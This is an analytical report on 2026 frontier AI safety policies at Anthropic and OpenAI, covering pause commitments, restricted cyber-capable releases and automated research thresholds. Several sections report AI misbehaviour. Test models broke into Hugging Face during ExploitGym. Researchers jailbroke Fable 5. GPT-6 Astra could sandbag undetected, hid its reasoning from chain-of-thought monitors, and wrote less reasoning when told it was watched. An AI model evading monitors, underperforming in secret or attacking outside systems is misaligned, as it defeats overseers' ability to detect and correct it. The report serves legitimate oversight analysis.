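Under the 2024 rule, doubt about a model's abilities led to stronger safeguards, but the 2026 commitments on competitors apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about those competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in and will have to use its judgement. This could be the usual case, because rivals keep their unreleased models secret.

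Waiting also uses up a lead, so the commitment to delay is most useful when safeguards are nearly ready. If Anthropic is four months ahead of a competitor and needs a year to finish its safeguards, then unless the competitor slows down too, the obligation would lapse after about four months, with eight months of work left.

Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In November, it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay was reportedly six weeks, with a possible extension in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

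### The collective-action argument

In a collective-action problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has reason not to do so alone. Anthropic argues that AI development could become such a problem because the risk to the world depends on every frontier developer. In its view, if one developer stops to build better safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research on leading models and to benefit the public, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

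In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how a leading company might make others safer. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls such effects a "Race to the Top" and says they are stronger for the company in front, but concedes that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

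#### An example with two developers

Suppose two fictional developers, Birch and Cedar, have equally capable models. If both continue as planned, Birch has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next five years. Cedar is less careful and has a 4 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − (0.99 × 0.96) = 4.96 percent.

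Birch could pause until it has better safeguards, which would reduce its own risk over the five years to 0.2 percent. The total then depends on how Cedar responds:

| What happens | Birch's risk | Cedar's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch does not pause | 1% | 4% | 4.96% |
| Birch pauses, and Cedar carries on as before | 0.2% | 4% | 4.19% |
| Birch pauses, and Cedar hires its researchers, wins its customers and speeds up | 0.2% | 5% | 5.19% |
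| Birch pauses, and Cedar or its government takes the warning seriously | 0.2% | 3% | 3.19% |

The pause raises the total only if it pushes Cedar's risk above about 4.8 percent. When risks are this small, a pause helps if it reduces the pausing company's risk by more than it increases everyone else's. Birch's pause can do harm only if it makes Cedar more dangerous than it would otherwise have been, however careless Cedar already is.

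The result also depends on which company pauses. If Cedar pauses and likewise reduces its risk by four-fifths, from 4 to 0.8 percent, Birch's risk would have to rise from 1 to about 4.2 percent before the total increased. The argument against pausing unilaterally is therefore strongest for the safest developer. Most developers probably think they are the safest, which was Campos's worry about the "white knight clause".

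If Cedar is years behind, Birch can pause for a while without much effect on the race, which is why Anthropic still promises to wait when it has a clear lead. The promise doesn't cover the second row of the table, where Birch and Cedar are level and Cedar is careless. A pause there would still reduce the total from 4.96 to 4.19 percent, but Anthropic's policy would not require a company in Birch's position to pause.

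Nobody has measured how rivals respond to a pause. The spread of safety frameworks and classifiers after 2023 suggests that Anthropic influences other companies, so losing its position could do some harm. But the same influence might persuade those companies to pause too. Amodei also thinks the Race to the Top works to some extent for companies that aren't leading, which suggests that Anthropic would keep some of its influence after a short delay. The collective-action argument is a much stronger reason to refuse a pause of years than a pause of weeks.

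### Objections and replies

The obvious objection is that the new rule does not oblige Anthropic to wait when restraint is most needed, which is when very capable models are close, competition is fiercest and a careless rival is most likely. Williams and Freund agree that dropping the pause commitment makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Pausing would have been a credible warning that might have led others to act. They doubt that Anthropic would have the same effect by admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report while defending the release.

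They were nevertheless less troubled than some other critics, because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause and because the footnote had always offered a way out. In their view, the company had three choices if it could not meet its own standard:

- pause, and fall behind
- keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its model added little risk even when this was untrue
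- drop the promise, explain why and add other measures

They prefer the last, which seems the right choice among the three, but Anthropic could also have promised a pause of limited length. A fixed delay of six or eight weeks would have reduced any lead only slightly, while giving the board and the Trust time to review the case and governments time to respond. The delay Anthropic announced in November suggests that it can tolerate a pause of this length.

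Other critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new rule. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Williams and Freund note that many readers had taken the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, but think it will have to rebuild trust by following the new policy. That will be harder now because readers know the company rewrote its old promises when they became difficult to keep.

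Williams and Freund also feared that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Roadmap or the Risk Reports. OpenAI and Google had already allowed arguments about rivals in 2025, but Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop, and others can now point out that even Anthropic found that promise unrealistic.

If the problem is collective, a company that recognizes this ought to press for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in March that Anthropic was doing less of this than its own reasoning required. Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection by proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in companies, limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves, and control the pace of frontier development. He still thinks halting AI development is neither feasible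 nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

Anthropic could also have bound itself more tightly without any risk of falling behind. Williams and Freund suggested minimum staffing or funding for the Roadmap's goals, and a board vote before the release of any model above a set level of capability. Neither would require the company to wait for a rival or a government. Williams and Freund were cautiously favourable overall, because they considered honesty about constraints better than a promise the company would not keep. They thought the reports and the Roadmap made up for some of what Anthropic had given up, but objected that it still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what the public may read.

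## Cyber capability and limited release from April to September 2026

Six weeks after its rewritten policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattack, so the company had to decide on other grounds who should get the model. OpenAI had such a threshold, and its model Astra reached the highest level that summer. Between Anthropic's announcement and Astra reaching that level, the US government intervened in both companies' releases.

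### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic gave access to the model to organisations that maintain software many others depend on. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

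The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, and attackers could have used it to search for the same ones. A limited release gave the software's maintainers a chance to fix the flaws first.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that its decision to limit the model's release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy would have allowed the company to sell the model to any customer. Anthropic's assessment under the policy had found the risk of catastrophe low in every area covered. The company expected the risk from new chemical and biological weapons to remain low even if it released the model to everyone, though it was quite uncertain about this.

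Anthropic was therefore more careful than its rules required. But because those rules hadn't imposed the restriction, they didn't specify when to lift it. The company said only that it needed better safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less dangerous model. Simon Willison, a software developer without access to the restricted model, thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

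The restriction on the general public lasted nine weeks. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to its vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence, but Anthropic had not published a standard in April to compare it with.

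Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A thief who copied the weights would therefore get the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. Anthropic's ASL-3 security is not designed to stop a state that specifically targets the company, and such a state might well want a model that can break into computers.

### The US government's intervention in June

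President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that directed several agencies to set up a voluntary programme for testing new models before release. Ten days later, the government used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it shut down both models for everyone.

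The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

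Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by law, with clear technical grounds.

The company then trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also flagged more harmless programming requests. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work with Anthropic as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to warn them quickly about significant jailbreaks.

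Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the order took a well-protected model off sale because of a minor weakness. The order also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence, some for two weeks and others for longer.

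Before OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology, asked the company to offer it only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind to an American AI company. Axios' source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

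OpenAI complied on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials had a stronger role and approved access customer by customer. OpenAI argued that this process should not become the norm because it kept the best tools from many people who needed them, including defenders.

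OpenAI's framework would have allowed a wider release with the safeguards for High capability. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, had found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox and produced some building blocks of an attack. OpenAI rated it below Critical because it had not put together a complete attack by itself. The government still restricted it, based on its resemblance to another company's model rather than any published threshold.

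To make such decisions more consistent, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could obtain it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability if eight other models could do the same. The proposal covers how developers should respond to the worst jailbreaks, but not what score would justify a government recall.

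### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's next problem arose inside its own research systems, where models taking a test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. The test measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened.

Incomplete monitoring probably contributed to the delay. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was its internal use of frontier models and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It had not monitored every test and training run in which a model could use tools.

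OpenAI responded by immediately stopping the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. The company also changed its lasting rules for research environments:

- Code written by a model must run in a more strongly isolated sandbox. The same applies to software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output.
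- Several independent controls must separate high-risk work from the internet, so that one breach does not open a way out.
- Staff must remove vulnerable shared services and reduce permanent access rights. OpenAI is also building automated attacks to test these boundaries continuously.

OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity with every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger systems that read the model's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

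If everything works as planned, a serious breach that the monitors notice should last about an hour, compared with the week it took OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face incident. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The percentage added to total computing power is smaller, because the total also includes other computing needed for training.

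OpenAI later concluded from new tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. But testers deliberately remove safeguards when they test for dangerous capabilities, so these tests can be among the most dangerous uses of a model.

### Astra from August 7 to September 3

OpenAI released Astra less than a month after first announcing that the model might be Critical:

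| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability; paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Described a two-week halt in some training; kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large run it had paused |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
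| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Fortune (2026) called the halt the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety, and linked it to the framework's commitment to pause at the Critical threshold. OpenAI's own accounts are more mixed. In September, the company said the two-week halt followed the Hugging Face incident and gave it time to secure its training systems. On August 7, however, it paused only the Astra work that did not meet the new rules.

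OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which makes the causes harder to separate. The threshold probably slowed Astra down, but OpenAI might have halted the same training for two weeks even without the threshold, because one of its tests had just led to an attack on another company.

The government played a smaller part than in June. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

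### The evidence that Astra was Critical

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's explanation of its decision closely follows the first condition. The company used automated tests, long attempts on real software supervised by its own experts, and an outside evaluation by Irregular.

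Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, an automated test based on 41 known flaws in browser software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the score may overstate Astra's ability because the model could have learned about the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than Sol on this test as well, and it found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

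The expert-supervised tests are closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its work. Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

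Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have used this evidence to argue against it, because the condition refers to "many" well-protected systems and OpenAI described only two such attacks in any detail. OpenAI applied the rating anyway, which counts against the fear that companies will always find a reason to say a burdensome threshold hasn't been met. But the rating was less of a burden than it might have been. OpenAI released the model 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, and part of the delay was due to Hugging Face.

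### Conditions in development, internal use and release

During development, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and restricted access to them. It required the strictest isolation for work with the model and monitored all of Astra's tool use, including outside training and tests.

Astra's cyber skills made the isolation harder to guarantee. OpenAI tested it on 22 pieces of software similar to those used in its internal systems, including some that control how data leaves a network. Astra broke through 10 of them, while Sol had broken through one. OpenAI said its security did not depend on any of these pieces because further layers surround them. That is a reasonable design, but the result suggests that the inner layers will stop fewer attacks as models improve.

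Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a check for signs that it might act against its developers' intentions, before broad internal use. OpenAI did not give a pass mark in its account of internal deployment. After the evaluation, OpenAI restricted Astra's use at first, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

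Anthropic had set a similar condition for Mythos Preview, holding a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use an early version widely from February 24. It still reported a few worrying actions by early internal versions, and problems it found in its own safety processes after using the model. A one-day review can stop an obviously unsafe model, but it is too short to reveal rare behaviour.

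*Before release*, OpenAI strengthened Astra's refusals, added monitoring for customers' use and limited access to the most advanced cyber skills.

#### Refusals

On a set of prompts designed to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent and Sol refused 59 percent. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had used attacking models to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which suggests that Astra had learned to do more than recognise familiar attacks.

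The refusal figures are for the model without the classifiers that also check customers' requests. When OpenAI tested the whole system, its automated search found new jailbreaks that got the system to help with attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. That is a better result than in February, when the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex in only about ten hours.

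#### Monitoring for customers

OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned model behaviour from use by its own staff to use by customers. The system checks Astra's reasoning and actions as the model works, and can pause or end a task if the model seems to be doing something its user did not authorise. Because the checks run alongside the model's work, a harmful action can happen before the system can stop it. For some types of API request, the system can send an alert but cannot stop the task.

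#### Access by type of user

OpenAI sets different limits for different users. Most people get the ordinary version. Vetted defenders can apply for a programme called Daybreak Blue, which allows more security work but keeps the monitoring. Accounts that seem risky get a stricter version that refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. The differences are large, as the share of test tasks that Astra completed shows:

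| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write code that proves a flaw can be exploited | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate an attacker to test a system's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and repairing flaws. It fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced requests, many of which were outside the programme's purpose.

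OpenAI first offered the advanced skills only to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Fortune reported that the company declined to name these organisations. Anthropic had named its main partners in April, so outsiders could judge whether they were sensible choices.

Sorting users by trust lets a company release a dangerous capability without giving it to everyone. It also makes vetted accounts a target, since an attacker who takes one over gets much more help than one who has to find a jailbreak. OpenAI requires stronger account security for Daybreak Blue and took extra steps to restrict access in high-risk countries. A dishonest employee at a vetted organisation would be harder to stop.

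### A model that can hide its reasoning

OpenAI said Astra could cause severe harm if people misused it or if it carried out an attack nobody had asked for. The evidence on unrequested attacks is less reassuring than the refusal figures.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted decoys (honeypots) in the surrounding systems to see whether the models would attack the decoys instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission for an action.

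But the AI Security Institute concluded that Astra also had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. Monitors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. When the institute asked models to follow particular constraints in this reasoning, Astra complied in 93 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematical problems without writing down any reasoning. The institute did not have time to finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring during longer tasks.

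In OpenAI's own tests, researchers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide this. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra underperforming in secret. Some of the results behind its other ratings, including those below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, therefore rest partly on the assumption that Astra was not secretly trying to underperform.

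In most of these tests, researchers instructed Astra to deceive them, so the results show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. But when researchers told Astra to attack a decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning, even though nobody had asked it to hide anything. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack. OpenAI monitors both actions and reasoning in its products, so it would probably notice an obvious break-in. However, sabotage disguised as ordinary programming got past its internal monitors in some tests.

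### The release under OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 rules

OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the model's risk was Medium or lower with safeguards in place. If Astra was Critical under that framework's definition, safeguards would have had to lower its rating by two levels, from Critical to Medium. It is uncertain whether Astra met the definition, because the wording covered attacks on all software and Irregular found targets that Astra could not break.

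Ordinary access might have passed the 2023 rule, because a model that completes 2.4 percent of requests for proof that a flaw can be exploited does not obviously give attackers much help. The version for vetted defenders would have been harder to approve, since it completes 92 percent of those requests and might still have rated High, though OpenAI could have counted the vetting as a safeguard. To continue developing Astra, OpenAI would also have needed dependable evidence that the model would not start a Critical-level attack unprompted. The decoy tests provide some evidence of this, but the monitoring results make it less dependable.

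The 2025 rules were easier to meet because they required a halt in development only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and controls. On August 7, OpenAI published a list of new controls in the same announcement as its finding, and continued the work that complied with them. If that list was enough, the halt could have ended almost immediately. A stricter reading would have stopped all work on Astra until OpenAI had also shown that the controls were adequate. OpenAI partly satisfied that reading by holding back its larger runs while it tightened security.

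The release required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended release and the company's leaders agreed, so the decision followed the 2025 procedure. Outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards met the required standard, because OpenAI had not published any threshold, such as a refusal rate or a rate of missed sabotage, that would have blocked the release.

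### Benefits for defenders and costs for other users

Defenders can use these models to fix software flaws before attackers find them, which is a strong case for release. OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it found in expert-supervised tests, and passed the findings to the software's maintainers. Anthropic's partners had been doing similar work since April.

A limited release gives its first users only a short head start. By June 26, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench. Large companies may be able to fix many flaws in that time, but hospitals and small businesses often take longer to install the fixes. A limited release therefore helps most if the first users maintain software that updates automatically, such as a browser. Anthropic's choice of partners fits this reasoning fairly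 well.

Much of the burden falls on people outside the trusted programmes. Suppose 1,000 people with ordinary access ask Astra to prove that a flaw can be exploited, and 990 of them are honest. If Astra refuses honest users and attackers alike at the 97.6 percent rate from OpenAI's test, it turns away about 966 honest users and 10 attackers. These numbers are only illustrative, because the test does not measure ordinary traffic. The refusals may still be worthwhile if one of those attackers could shut down a power grid, but then the honest users need a quick way to get vetted.

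OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Its monitors could interrupt long tasks by mistake. Customers using ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex could review a paused action and continue, but tasks run through the API stopped. Because customers can easily notice and complain about these interruptions, while nobody sees the attacks that the safeguards prevent, OpenAI faces steady commercial pressure to loosen the safeguards.

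OpenAI wrote the standard for Astra's safeguards, ran most of the tests, approved the results and would decide how far to loosen the safeguards. Irregular, the AI Security Institute and the private testers could report weaknesses but did not decide whether to release Astra. OpenAI released it two days after the public confirmation that it was Critical, and the detailed evidence came out only on the day of release.

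Six days later, OpenAI revised its account of Astra's alignment. It explained more fully how the decoy tests related to the model's training and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Outside reviewers could have asked for both changes before the release if they had received the evidence in August.

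## Conditions on internal use and AI research in autumn 2026

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview widely on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. During those weeks the model could write code, run experiments and help prepare its successors, and conditions on release did not apply to that work. If a model speeds up research, much of the effect comes before its launch. In the same period, a model that writes training software or grades the answers the next model learns from may pass on its defects, and refusing to sell it later would not remove them from the next model.

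Models already do a good deal of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and AI agents can hand hours of work to other agents. Research doesn't necessarily move eight times as fast, since the amount of code doesn't measure its quality and experiments still have to wait for computers. Anthropic also said it had not reached recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

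### What counts as automated research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. OpenAI set two levels a month later, when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic replaced its two levels with a new version in February 2026 and last revised that version in July.

| Threshold | What meets it | What the company must then do |
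|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower level (2025) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company | ASL-3 security and a written case that it has dealt with misalignment |
| Anthropic, upper level (2025) | A model can dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security |
| Anthropic (2026) | Models can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Carry out its own plans for security and alignment; delay only in certain competitive situations |
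| OpenAI, High | A model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | The security controls that OpenAI requires for High models |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model outperforms human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

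OpenAI's High level is probably the second easiest of these to reach, after Anthropic's old lower level, because people still direct the work. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below it in September. OpenAI's highest level requires much more acceleration than Anthropic's (five times the earlier speed, compared with twice), but reaching it has a heavier consequence. OpenAI's speed test would also give a late warning. If a generation takes four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, at least three new generations would exist by the time the company had seen the pace hold for several months. To stop earlier, it would have to recognise the superhuman researcher directly.

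Under its current policy, Anthropic counts the cost of replacing its staff with models as competitive if it is within a factor of five of what the staff cost. Models that do the same research for three times the price would therefore meet the threshold. This is sensible because the price of running a model of a given ability tends to fall.

The speed test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help. The new rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that doubled its progress only by hiring people and buying chips would not meet the test. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further.

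The threshold formally covers research in other fields, such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, where it thinks models are strongest and results are easier to assess.

### Twice the progress and twice the output

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective gain is

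3 × 3 = 9-fold.

A second year at this rate multiplies the result by nine again. Two years of progress in one year is therefore

9 × 9 = 81-fold,

and not 18-fold, because the gains multiply. At the normal rate, effective computing power grows by about 20 percent a month. At double the rate, it grows by about 44 percent.

Doubling researchers' output would have a much smaller effect. Suppose AI doubles their output but doesn't change how many chips the company can buy. Computing power still triples in a year, and if algorithms improve twice as fast, they become nine times as efficient. The total gain is 27-fold, or one and a half years of normal progress.

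Even that is optimistic, because extra researchers often try less promising ideas or wait for the same computers. The table adds an invented case in which doubling research output makes algorithms improve only 40 percent faster:

| | Computing power | Algorithms | Total gain in a year | Speed compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Output doubles and algorithms improve 40 percent faster | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
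| Output doubles and algorithms improve twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's threshold | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

With the usual growth in computing power, the company would need to make three years of algorithmic progress in one year to reach the threshold. A survey in which engineers say they get twice as much done would be very weak evidence of such progress, as would a count of lines of code.

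In July, Anthropic also decided that the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress from slowing down, because the total rate hasn't risen and may well stay constant. Suppose good ideas become so hard to find that the yearly gain without AI would fall from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI research tools keep it at 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the tools, since two years of 3-fold gains make a 9-fold gain, but the threshold is still not met. The company wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this has been difficult to define.

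That is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose. In this example, however, AI systems would account for half of the company's progress, and the company might have lost much of its ability to check their work without any change in the speed test's result.

### The finding of November 10

In an amended prospectus for its share sale, filed on November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the speed test. Zinner, who compared successive versions of the prospectus, reports that the company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

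In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it was uncertain but thought the model had not met the threshold. It also did not think the model was close to replacing its research staff. These statements are compatible because the speed test concerns the trend across several models, and the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it only expects.

Forecasts are useful in such a rule because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

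The figures for the summer were close to the threshold. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated from leading indicators that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up came mostly from causes other than AI, but thought its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. METR, which read the unredacted report, calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the acceleration was a factor of 1.97. In the 9-fold example, the gap between 1.97 and 2 would mean a yearly gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, a difference that no existing benchmark is likely to detect reliably.

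METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not. METR also thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration. An outside group could examine this evidence, but the November finding depends on forecasts. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

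Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The prospectus was a reasonable place to warn investors, who can sue over misleading statements. But a reader who followed the policy only through the company's safety pages would have missed the most important finding made under it so far.

### What the finding required

Anthropic's 2025 policy would have called for security against state attackers at this point, with a pause in training as the last resort. The 2026 finding required neither measure and did not limit what staff could do with current models.

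It did make Anthropic's own plans for this threshold more urgent, but the company had adopted them as goals in any case and had already finished some of the work. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

It is less clear whether the finding made an outside review compulsory. A review is required for heavily redacted Risk Reports on models that cross the research threshold, but in November Anthropic had found the threshold met without identifying any such model. Read literally, the rule requires no review until a report covers one, which is odd because the test deliberately looks at the trend across models.

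Anthropic's two commitments to delay don't clearly apply either. One requires a clear lead, which would be hard to show, since Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other applies only if every competitor near the threshold has strong safeguards. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold with no safeguard at the recommended level and continue without breaking its policy.

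### Reviews before internal use

The 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview came before wide internal use and could have blocked it. Anthropic's policy does not specify a result a model must achieve at this stage. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about development and deployment. If staff start using a significantly riskier model between two Risk Reports, the next report must explain how the company decided to allow this and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This requirement may discourage careless decisions, but by the time the report appears, the model will have been in use for weeks or months.

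OpenAI likewise required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before broad internal use. Its framework for complying with Californian and European law is narrower. OpenAI applies that framework's assessments to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A well-behaved model that doubled the speed of the company's research would not obviously be covered.

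Reviewing a single model is also a poor way to measure the pace of research. Ten models in a row could each pass an alignment test and together shorten the time between generations from a year to two months. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion in its October roadmap. EconoTimes reports that the company treats research speed and the safeguards on particular models as separate policy questions. If it decides not to publish its planned framework on research speed by January 15, it will explain why.

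### The measures announced on November 30

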